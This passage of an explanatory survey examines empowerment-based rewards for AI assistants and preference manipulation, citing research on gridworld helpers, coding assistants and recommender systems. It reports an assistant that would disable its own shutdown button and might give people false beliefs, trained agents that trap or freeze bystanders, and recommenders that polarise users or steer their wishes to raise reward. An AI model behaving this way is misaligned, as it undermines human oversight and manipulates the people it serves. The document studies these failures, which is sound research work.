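Cannell makes a bolder claim, which is that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values because it would only have to empower us. He starts from what researchers call instrumental convergence: knowledge, health, money and influence are useful for nearly any long-term goal, so capable agents with quite different goals will all seek them. He then argues that at least one of the following must be true:

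1. Instrumental convergence is false in realistic environments.
2. Seeking approximate empowerment is not useful to a general AI.
3. A general AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell finds the first three hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. Developers would then have to adapt the mechanisms an AI uses to seek power for itself so that it empowers people instead. He argues that nearly every technical objection to an AI that empowers people also applies to one that empowers itself, so anyone who fears the selfish kind should accept that the altruistic kind is possible. He also expects the human values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change over time, which makes it dangerous to build today's version of them into a machine.

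The best reply is Zhao's, that human empowerment is not safe to maximise because people's desires can conflict with their empowerment and, as the lander shows, too much empowerment can be bad for them. Cannell conceded part of this. He said that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want, which is why his title says "almost", and that the short-term part should be easier to model. Zhao disagreed that the hovering was due merely to a badly chosen setting, and doubted that anyone could easily say where the long term begins.

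Instrumental convergence supports Zhao's side, because it explains why power is useful as a means to other things, and people accumulate means in order to use them. Cannell himself says that intelligent agents eventually exploit the control they have gained. But an assistant whose final goal is the old man's power has no reason to let him use it. The comparison with selfish AI also fails here, because a trustee who never lets you spend your money harms you, while a miser mostly harms himself.

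Another commenter raised the problem of human mistakes. A perfectly rational person would never need protection from an option, so an assistant that models people as rational will give them dangerous ones. To avoid this, it would need a model of human irrationality, and the commenter thought that building one would involve most of the difficulty of aligning an AI. The reply was that the assistant can rely on its own, better understanding of the world. It should put a fence at the top of the stairs even if a child doesn't see why, because a fall could disable or kill the child. That works for toddlers, but a better understanding of the consequences is also the usual justification for paternalism toward adults, and an assistant that acts on it may also overrule an adult who wants to use the hang-glider.

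### Counting only the options that people use

Later researchers have tried to repair the measure itself. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the best possible control with the control that a person's actual behaviour exerts. Their "effective empowerment" is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the situation at that step, s⁺ is a situation at a random later time, and γ makes distant steps count for less. Since no maximum appears, an assistant gains nothing by keeping open a road that nobody would take.

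This version is also easier to estimate. The assistant learns to predict the future with and without knowing the person's current action, and its reward is how much the action changes the prediction. In a version of the block grid with up to 10 blocks, this assistant did much better than the one by Du and colleagues, which did worse than a random assistant on the harder grids. It also did better in Overcooked, a cooking game, alongside a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91.3 with the new assistant, 69.3 with one that acted at random and 5.1 with the older empowerment method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant ignored a pot that was nearly full, waited to see where the cook put an onion, and added another to the same pot.

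Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and getting what you want:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward the person achieves).

Here β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. If effective empowerment is high, the person's average reward can't be very low. But the average covers all the goals the person might have, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over every possible situation and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. An assistant could satisfy this bound and still obstruct the one goal a particular person has. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a family that has fewer holiday options after having a child, and they say assistants should not stand in the way of families having children.

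Basing the measure on actual behaviour creates a new problem, because an action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about it. If the woman turns towards the tunnel 90% of the time, her choice carries at most 0.47 bits, but if she is equally likely to go either way, it can carry 1 bit. With many users, much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing who wants what, which is harmless, but with one user whose habits are familiar, the reward favours situations in which she is undecided.

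### Stopping where the decision starts

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often start well but go on to make decisions that belong to the programmer, who then has to find and undo the part that went wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious code and then stop.

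They needed no ratings from users. Given a finished program, they cut it at a random point and asked a language model how predictable the next stretch was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold:

longest i such that −log p(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

Tokens are the short chunks of text that the model handles. If the threshold is a probability of 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and then 0.34. The assistant therefore learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Predictable text carries little information about where a program is heading, so writing it gives the programmer little empowerment. Their choice matters at the surprising token.

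In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained one whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. They preferred this assistant 78% of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Some of this may be because programmers like to be interrupted less. Tests with simulated programmers provide better evidence for the method itself, because the researchers compared it with several assistants that also kept their suggestions short, and it led to more correct programs.

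This is the most practical of the repairs, and it avoids the problem of the hovering lander. The programmer can reject any suggestion, and the assistant learns to copy stretches of text that the researchers chose in advance rather than searching for actions that would raise a score. Because the assistant does not search in this way, its success is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do if it were maximising somebody's empowerment.

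Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could recognise when someone would predictably take an action and take it for them. This assumes that a predictable choice is unimportant. Nearly everyone ticks the same box on a hospital consent form, but a patient may still want to tick it personally. An agent that ticks it automatically also removes the patient's chance to refuse.

### Counting goals

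Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, changed what the assistant counts. They define a person's power as, roughly, the number of goals that the person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that they would achieve it if they tried, given their habits, their limited attention and what they expect of others. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits.

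This measure deals directly with human mistakes. Under the original definition, an assistant should offer as many choices as possible. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to pick the right item than any particular wrong one, but who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. The best number of items is then about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the answer is about 6. The person finds the right item on a menu of 6 about 60% of the time, which gives them 1.1 bits of power, while a menu of 20 would give them only 0.65.

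The reward also gives the assistant a reason to let people make irreversible choices. If it never carried out irreversible orders, people could not achieve the goals that depend on them, and would have less power from the start. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) considers a person who gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time. By the paper's formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once and then obeys. An assistant like this would query the sale of the old man's house and then let it go through.

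However, the formal result assumes a robot that optimizes only the person's present power. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham note that a robot that gives more weight to the future asks for confirmation more often. They argue, but do not prove, that such a robot will still obey in the end. The two papers contain only one experiment, a small one in a grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go.

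Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot could still cause problems. It would withhold something dangerous unless it believed that the person would most probably not come to harm, so the hang-glider pilot may still have to convince it. In some situations it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if believing the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. It would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because the people who rely on it would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if it considered itself helpful enough.

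They suggest that these effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But this argument relies on the same measure the robot is maximising, which they acknowledge will almost certainly miss important aspects of power. They therefore want the robot to maximise it only "softly", by favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

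Much also depends on the assistant's model of the person. If the assistant concludes that the old man is getting confused and lowers his β from 2 to 1, the best menu shrinks from six items to two. The estimate might be right, but if it is wrong, he has few ways to show it, because watching him choose between two items gives the assistant much less evidence of how well he would handle six.

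## Empowering one person at another's expense

In the empowerment experiments described so far, the assistant had only one person to help. Homes and hospitals also have relatives, carers and visitors, and an assistant can increase one person's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this problem in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, using a user the assistant tries to help and a bystander it affects but doesn't try to help.

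### Two people, one assistant and some boxes

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small simulated worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal and earn 1 point for reaching it. Neither gains or loses anything when the other arrives. The assistant can move boxes, but when it is rewarded for the user's empowerment, it can't see either person's goal.

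The researchers estimated empowerment by simulation. The user makes one move, everybody then moves at random for two more steps, and the program records the user's final position. It repeats this many times for each possible first move. The user's score is the mutual information between the first move and the final position. The researchers calculated the bystander's score the same way, to see how each assistant had affected them.

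The experiment compared four assistants. The first maximised the user's empowerment, and the second inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The third maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and the fourth acted at random, as a baseline. The bystander counted as disempowered if an assistant left them with less empowerment than the random one did.

### Ways to shut somebody out

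In one grid, the assistant pushes a box into a hallway, which gives the user room to move but traps the bystander. The assistant could pull the box back out but never does, even though it could have helped the user just as much without trapping anyone. The two people's interests hardly conflict, but the harmless option earns no more reward than the harmful one, so training gives the assistant no reason to prefer it.

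The researchers also looked closely at four grids in which the bystander had lost a great deal, one for each set of abilities they gave the assistant:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, and it spent the rest of the episode standing on the goal while the bystander kept trying to get there.
- An assistant that could push and pull gathered boxes from the sides of the grid into a narrow gap and stood in the gap until the user came that way. This varied a lot between training runs.
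- An assistant that could move any box from a distance left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so clearing it did nothing to help the user get there.
- The last assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. It learned to do this whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby.

An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment can learn to freeze other people in place, even without a specific reward for doing so. This can happen if those people are sometimes in the way and the reward doesn't account for them.

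### How often it happens

In one test, the researchers generated 110 layouts by varying the positions of a goal and of a key that people had to collect first. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The layouts resemble one another, however, so these cases are closer to variations of one failure than to independent findings.

A broader test used 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each set of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off than with the random assistant.

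| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem is common in these grids, but it is not limited to empowerment. Inferring the goal did no better with the weaker assistants and much worse with the stronger ones. The freeze action made the biggest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so there is less to gain from stopping them. This hypothesis fits the figures, and it implies that an empowerment reward can produce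 the freezing assistant described above but usually does not.

Making the assistant more capable didn't always increase the harm to the bystander. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and some of them don't affect the bystander.

The choice of baseline makes all of these percentages harder to interpret. The bystander trapped in the corner would have been just as stuck with no assistant, but counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed them. The percentages therefore combine cases in which the assistant reduced the bystander's power with cases in which it failed to help.

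Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the bystander's loss. They consider actions that raise the user's empowerment while lowering the bystander's by at least δ. If η measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one, with later steps counting for less, then

bystander's loss ≥ ηδ − ε,

where ε is the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. With η = 10, δ = 0.3 bits and ε = 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. The formula adds up the damage once you know how the assistant behaves, but it doesn't predict which assistants will learn to behave that way.

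The researchers acknowledge that the people are simulated and that their hand-designed grids need a bottleneck, a place where one obstruction can cut somebody off. The simulated bystander also never adapts. A real person who found a box in the hallway would shout or move it. That might protect a healthy adult in a shared house, but probably not a patient who can't get out of bed.

### Putting the bystander into the reward

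The obvious repair is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment:

reward = E_user + E_bystander.

Yang and colleagues tried this joint empowerment on the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached their goal more successfully, but the user's reward fell significantly.

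Whether that is a fault depends on what the assistant is for. A family might accept a slightly less useful assistant that doesn't trap the children, but a customer who has paid for a personal assistant might not. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to favour. They add that the method becomes harder to use with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

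An assistant may not even represent the other people it affects. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants based on language models and found that many are still organised around one user. Standard chat formats have a single "user" role, and common training methods reduce people's preferences to one score. Yet the assistants affect people who never use them, for example by listening in a shared room or storing information about a friend. The review included only studies that described some such risk, so it can't show how common the harm is, but it does show that the problem of overlooked bystanders also occurs outside gridworld experiments.

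### How to add people up

Even after a designer has decided who counts, a plain sum is only one way of combining their scores. Heitzig and Potham, whose measure of power counts the goals a person could achieve, propose a rule that favours whoever has less:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

The sum runs over the people affected, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that the designer chooses. A larger ξ gives more protection to the person with the least power.

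Suppose that the old man's sister moves in, and the assistant has to decide where to park his mobility scooter. In the shared hallway it is easy for him to reach, but she can barely get past it. In the shed it is less convenient for him, and she can come and go. With invented figures and ξ = 1, the two rules disagree:

| Where the scooter goes | His power | Her power | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
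| Hallway | 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 | 0.91 |
| Shed | 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 | 1.42 |

For the hallway, P is −log₂(2⁻⁵ + 2⁻¹) = −log₂ 0.531, or about 0.91. For the shed, it is −log₂(2⁻³ + 2⁻²) = −log₂ 0.375, or about 1.42. Maximizing the plain sum, or the man's power alone, would leave the scooter in the hallway. Maximizing P would put it in the shed, because her gain of one bit raises P more than his loss of two bits lowers it.

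Maximising joint empowerment can still disempower a bystander whenever the user gains more bits than the bystander loses. Those bits may also be worth more to one of them than to the other. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that someone can have a great deal of empowerment over things irrelevant to any goal they might hold. A sum of empowerment could therefore weigh one person's ability to leave the house against another's control over the colour of the lamps.

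Heitzig and Potham's rule is especially protective of a person's last bit, meaning a choice between two certain outcomes. Suppose everyone has one bit. Taking it from one person can't be made up for by any increase, however large, in the power of k others, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protects the sister's last choice against any benefit to one other person. With ξ = 4, it protects that choice against any benefit to 15 others, and with ξ = 10, to 1,023 others. Heitzig and Potham accept that this might seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The rule also usually favours splitting resources equally, except when a resource is worth far more whole than divided, as with a single train ticket.

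Philosophers and economists have argued about this choice for decades. The economist John Harsanyi favoured maximising a sum of people's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, and economists turned his idea into "maximin", a rule that gives the worst-off absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that Rawls meant his principle to apply to primary goods, not utilities. Primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, are useful for almost any plan of life. His principle therefore suits a reward based on what people can do more than one based on how happy they are.

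Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), with 2,508 participants in five studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some positions were much richer than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had plenty. Some participants chose before they knew their own position, and the rest chose afterwards.

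In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high as those of people who knew their position. The researchers then moved people to new positions, and some in that study who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

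This gives some support to a rule like Heitzig and Potham's, but the preference may depend on how the options are described. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", showed no clear effect. Also, the assistant in the game only added to people's harvests, whereas moving the scooter takes something away from the man, which people may be less willing to approve of.

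A designer might instead keep the sum and give each person a weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that when people hold different beliefs, fixed weights can leave everyone expecting less than they could get. Suppose the man is 90% sure it will rain on Saturday and his sister is 90% sure it won't. If the assistant works for him all day if it rains and for her all day if it doesn't, each of them expects to get 90% of its time. Both would prefer this to an even split, but an assistant that maximizes a sum with fixed weights has no reason to offer it, because the weights don't shift towards whoever turns out to be right.

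People can also game the assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that learns what several people want by watching them. It can't satisfy all of them perfectly, so each has a reason to misrepresent their preferences to get a better result. An empowerment reward is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on what anybody says they want. But under a rule that favours the worse-off, the man and his sister would both have a reason to seem more helpless than they are. That could backfire with Heitzig and Potham's robot, which offers fewer options to people it considers unreliable.

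## Rewards that change what the person wants

What a person wants next year may conflict with what he wants now, just as two people's wants may conflict. An assistant can't turn the old man into his sister, but it may be able to change what he wants so that he is easier to please later.

Induced preference change occurs when the agent's own actions change what a person wants. Suppose the man likes going out, but rain, lost card games and quarrels with his brother lower his contentment score. Television never lowers it. So the assistant starts another episode just as he reaches for his coat, and mentions how cold it is. After some months he no longer wants to go out. When his son asks whether he is content, he truthfully says yes.

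When an assistant changes what the man wants, there may be nothing to uncover, whereas a blood test would reveal a sedative and a letter from the hospital would expose a false all-clear. The man knows where he is and what he is doing, and he enjoys it. His saying so sincerely is no evidence that the assistant helped him, because the assistant could have produced the same answer by changing his standards.

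### Activity or the sofa

In this invented example, a month of activity is worth 5 to him at first, and a month on the sofa is worth 2. After three months of steering, activity is worth 1 and the sofa 9. If the assistant leaves him alone, he stays active and his wishes don't change. The figures below compare a year with steering to a year without it.

| Wishes used to score the year | Left alone | Steered to the sofa |
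|---|---|---|
| His first wishes | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| His last wishes after steering | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × 9 = 108 |
| His wishes at the time | 12 × 5 = 60 | 3 × 2 + 9 × 9 = 87 |

Scoring the assistant by the wishes the person ends up with rewards manipulation, because steering him gives him wishes by which the steering scores well. Scoring by the wishes he has at the time also rewards manipulation if the assistant looks at least six months ahead. Over five months, leaving him alone scores 25 and steering him scores 24.

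Judging outcomes by his first wishes protects him from the steering, but it leads to paternalism if he changes for his own reasons. Suppose he tires of the card club and discovers he loves old films. The assistant still counts a month of activity as 5 and a month on the sofa as 2, so it gains by nagging him out of the house.

A third rule lets the assistant act only if both sets of wishes agree. They disagree about the sofa, so it does nothing, which is right in this case. But the rule also stops the assistant from helping in the reverse case, where the man has barely left the sofa since his wife died. He values it at 9, and a few weeks of encouragement would restore his old pleasure in going out. The assistant again does nothing, because encouraging him would go against his present wishes.

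### Modelling a person who can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a family of them, and the agent's actions affect which one the person currently holds:

(s′, θ′) ~ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), with each step judged by some R_θ(s, a, s′).

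Here s is the outside situation, a is the agent's action, and s′ is the situation that follows. θ is everything in the person's head that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and θ′ is its next value. T gives the probabilities of s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different state of mind. The model doesn't specify which R_θ should count, so the designer has to choose.

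The agent influences the person if θ develops differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's wishes at that step, then over three steps the AI gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him the theories and 30 for leaving him alone, so it scores higher by converting him.

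A defender of this way of scoring could reply that Bob is better off if the numbers are right. That requires his scores before and after the change to be on the same scale, and philosophers and economists dispute whether they can be. Making the earlier Bob's objection strong enough to block the influence doesn't settle the matter either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the later Bob could raise his enthusiasm in response, and so on without end.

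Another example uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired, lying on the couch and scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Many people would protect Bob from the influence but let the trainer nudge Diana. If both intuitions are right, any general rule that uses only these numbers will get at least one of the cases wrong. A designer would have to add the missing information to the model, perhaps whether the AI deceived anyone or what Diana had asked for beforehand.

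### Eight answers and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps to show where these notions go wrong. A man named Derek badly wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

| What the AI maximises | A way it goes wrong |
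|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's wishes at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Satisfaction by their final wishes | Converts Bob, even if it looks only one step ahead |
| Satisfaction by their initial wishes | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Satisfaction by the wishes they would have had without the AI | Makes Derek a poet; can't improve on how wishes develop naturally |
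| Satisfaction by current wishes, with no influence on how wishes develop | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Serves clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
| Satisfaction by one set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| An improvement on doing nothing by every set of wishes | Often permits only doing nothing |

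The Derek case shows that an AI can have a reason to change a person's wishes even if it serves only the initial ones and ignores all later changes. If the AI can satisfy Derek's initial wishes only by turning him into someone with different wishes, it will do so. It will also keep encouraging him to write poetry after he wants to stop.

The last notion is the paper's own proposal. A policy π, compared with the policy of doing nothing, π₀, must satisfy

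expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of π₀ under R_θ, for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that no other passing policy improves on. This sometimes allows it to intervene. In an example about a man who drinks too little water, the rule permits the AI to make him more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more, an outcome the paper calls hard to judge. For Bob and Diana, however, only doing nothing passes.

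Shortening the planning horizon solves only part of the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for slow influence, as with the man whom the assistant had to steer for at least six months before the reward justified the effort. But it also leaves delayed harm out of the planning. Clickbait gets the next click but reduces trust later, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

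Carroll and colleagues found that all eight notions either err towards unwanted influence or are too cautious. They showed this with counterexamples, which don't rule out a ninth notion that works. But they also assumed that the AI knows every reward function a person could have and how each arises, so better knowledge of what people want wouldn't by itself remove the difficulty. The difficulty also affects existing systems. Recommenders that learn to maximise engagement over time roughly follow the first row of the table, and training on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the second.

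### Recommender systems that shift tastes

The best-known experiments on this problem simulated recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) had a learning agent make 30 recommendations to each user. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the agent's reward was the number of clicks. For example, a user on the moderate left began with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. The agent could change users in only one way, which was based on research into social media. Seeing posts from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

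The agent learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and applied the same strategy to new users with more extreme views. Centrists didn't polarise in this simulation, so it showed them the articles they preferred.

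Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and distinguish it from tampering with a reward function. The click count stays accurate, as the contentment score does when the old man takes a sedative. Their test for user tampering is whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations could not affect people's preferences. If so, the system is exploiting its power to change those preferences.

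A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then kept to whichever had done best. This suggests that a platform might lose little reward by avoiding deliberate polarisation. However, about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the simpler recommender isn't free of polarisation either.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, evaluated such steering by the preferences users had beforehand. They simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle and could move around it. Users in some regions of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximised long-run engagement, and another maximised engagement only at the next step.

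| Standard for judging the recommendations | Long-run recommender | Next-step recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Tastes users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 |

The long-run recommender did better on the measure a company would normally see, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The next-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which a recommender could score higher by steering users, and they acknowledge that this may not be true in real settings. Neither simulation shows how often real recommenders steer users.

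Later evidence comes from real people but addresses narrower questions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. So a platform can affect political attitudes, whether or not this increases its algorithm's reward. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social good led to a lasting rise in engagement, because the recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign. The recommender may have discovered tastes people already had.

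*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring a change in what people want. Researchers varied how strongly a conversational AI sought a relationship with users. Relationship-seeking versions raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points. The effect was strongest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, and a single exposure made no difference a month later. Because the researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves, the experiment shows that an AI can make people want more of it, but not that a reward taught it to do so.

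People may also resist attempts to change what they want. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences, which lets their opinions drift back towards a baseline. Surveys suggest that real users also choose strategically what to consume. If tastes recover this way, a system has to keep steering people, which is harder for a website they can close than for an assistant that runs their home.

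### Sour grapes and the experience machine

Long before recommender systems existed, philosophers had reasons to doubt that people are well off just because their wishes are satisfied. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form without intending to when they adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the oppression of women. Someone who has never had a chance of education or good health may learn not to want them, so a survey of satisfaction can make severe deprivation look acceptable. Sen and Nussbaum both favoured asking what people are able to do and be.

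If an assistant keeps an old man's front door locked on Sundays, he may eventually stop wanting to visit his brother. His preference has adapted, like that of the fox in the fable who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. But nobody gained when the fox gave up, whereas the assistant earns a higher score once the man stops minding, so it has a reason to keep the door locked.

Adapting one's preferences isn't always a misfortune. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess hasn't made a mistake, and it would be insulting to insist that she still really wants to run. The idea of adaptive preferences gives a reason to examine how a preference arose, but it doesn't show that the preference is worthless.

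In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you would plug in for life, and argued that people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

His question lets the person decide whether to enter the tank. An agent rewarded for someone else's happiness might never ask. If it connects the old man to the machine while he sleeps, and he believes he is winning at cards, he will say that all is well. Asking him then whether he wants to be connected proves nothing, because he doesn't know he is in the machine.

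Nozick's argument is harder to apply to the man on the sofa. He isn't deceived, he is really watching television, and he knows that he has stopped seeing his friends. If the assistant has wronged him, it is because of how it led him to want this life, or because of what he lost by living it.

### Doing what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even an assistant that faithfully does what its owner means it to do would gradually weaken people's control over their own lives. They use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to affect the world and direct their own future.

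Intentions have causes, including biology, upbringing and other people. An AI that advises somebody every day becomes another cause. If it is also trying to fulfil that person's intentions, it can succeed by making those intentions simpler and more predictable. The person then seriously considers fewer options with each round of advice, until one choice dominates. This can happen even if the AI is not malicious and does not seek power for itself.

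Mitelut and colleagues don't expect people to notice. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and produces a feeling of control when the prediction matches what happens. This feeling helps people tell whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it, but not where the idea of moving it came from. The old man rightly feels that he is the one reaching for the remote control, wherever the idea came from.

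Their simulations included AI systems that were truthful and never coerced anybody, but chance biases in the advice could still grow over time. Systems that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even with an influence ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

The paper goes too far in treating loss of agency as an inevitable result of such optimisation. An assistant that carries out today's request and gains nothing if tomorrow's is easier has no incentive to simplify what its owner wants. Biased advice could still narrow the owner's choices by accident, depending on how strong the bias is and how much other advice they hear. The paper's argument is much stronger for a system that learns over months from how well it has satisfied the same person.

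Rewarding empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues first defined it wouldn't prevent this either. That measure counts what the man could do if he tried, and he can still put on his coat and leave. Mitelut and colleagues want designers to protect agency as a separate goal, and expect AI systems to do more of the assessing. This creates another risk of paternalism, because an assistant would be judging whether its owner's choices were good for his agency.

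### Teaching, friendship and steering

One objection is that all teaching and friendship change what people want. A good music teacher, for example, changes some pupils' tastes. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and note that schools deliberately cultivate values such as fairness and that public health campaigns try to change the desire to smoke. They regard influence as unavoidable, and criticise the rule that every set of wishes must agree because following it would often mean doing nothing.

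One proposed limit on how an AI may change someone is that the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values should not come into lasting conflict. Another is that the person should afterwards endorse the whole course of events. The first would rule out an assistant that fills an old man's evenings with television while he still thinks of himself as a loyal friend. The second might not, because he would be judging the result with preferences the assistant had already changed. An assistant that also changed his idea of himself could satisfy both limits.

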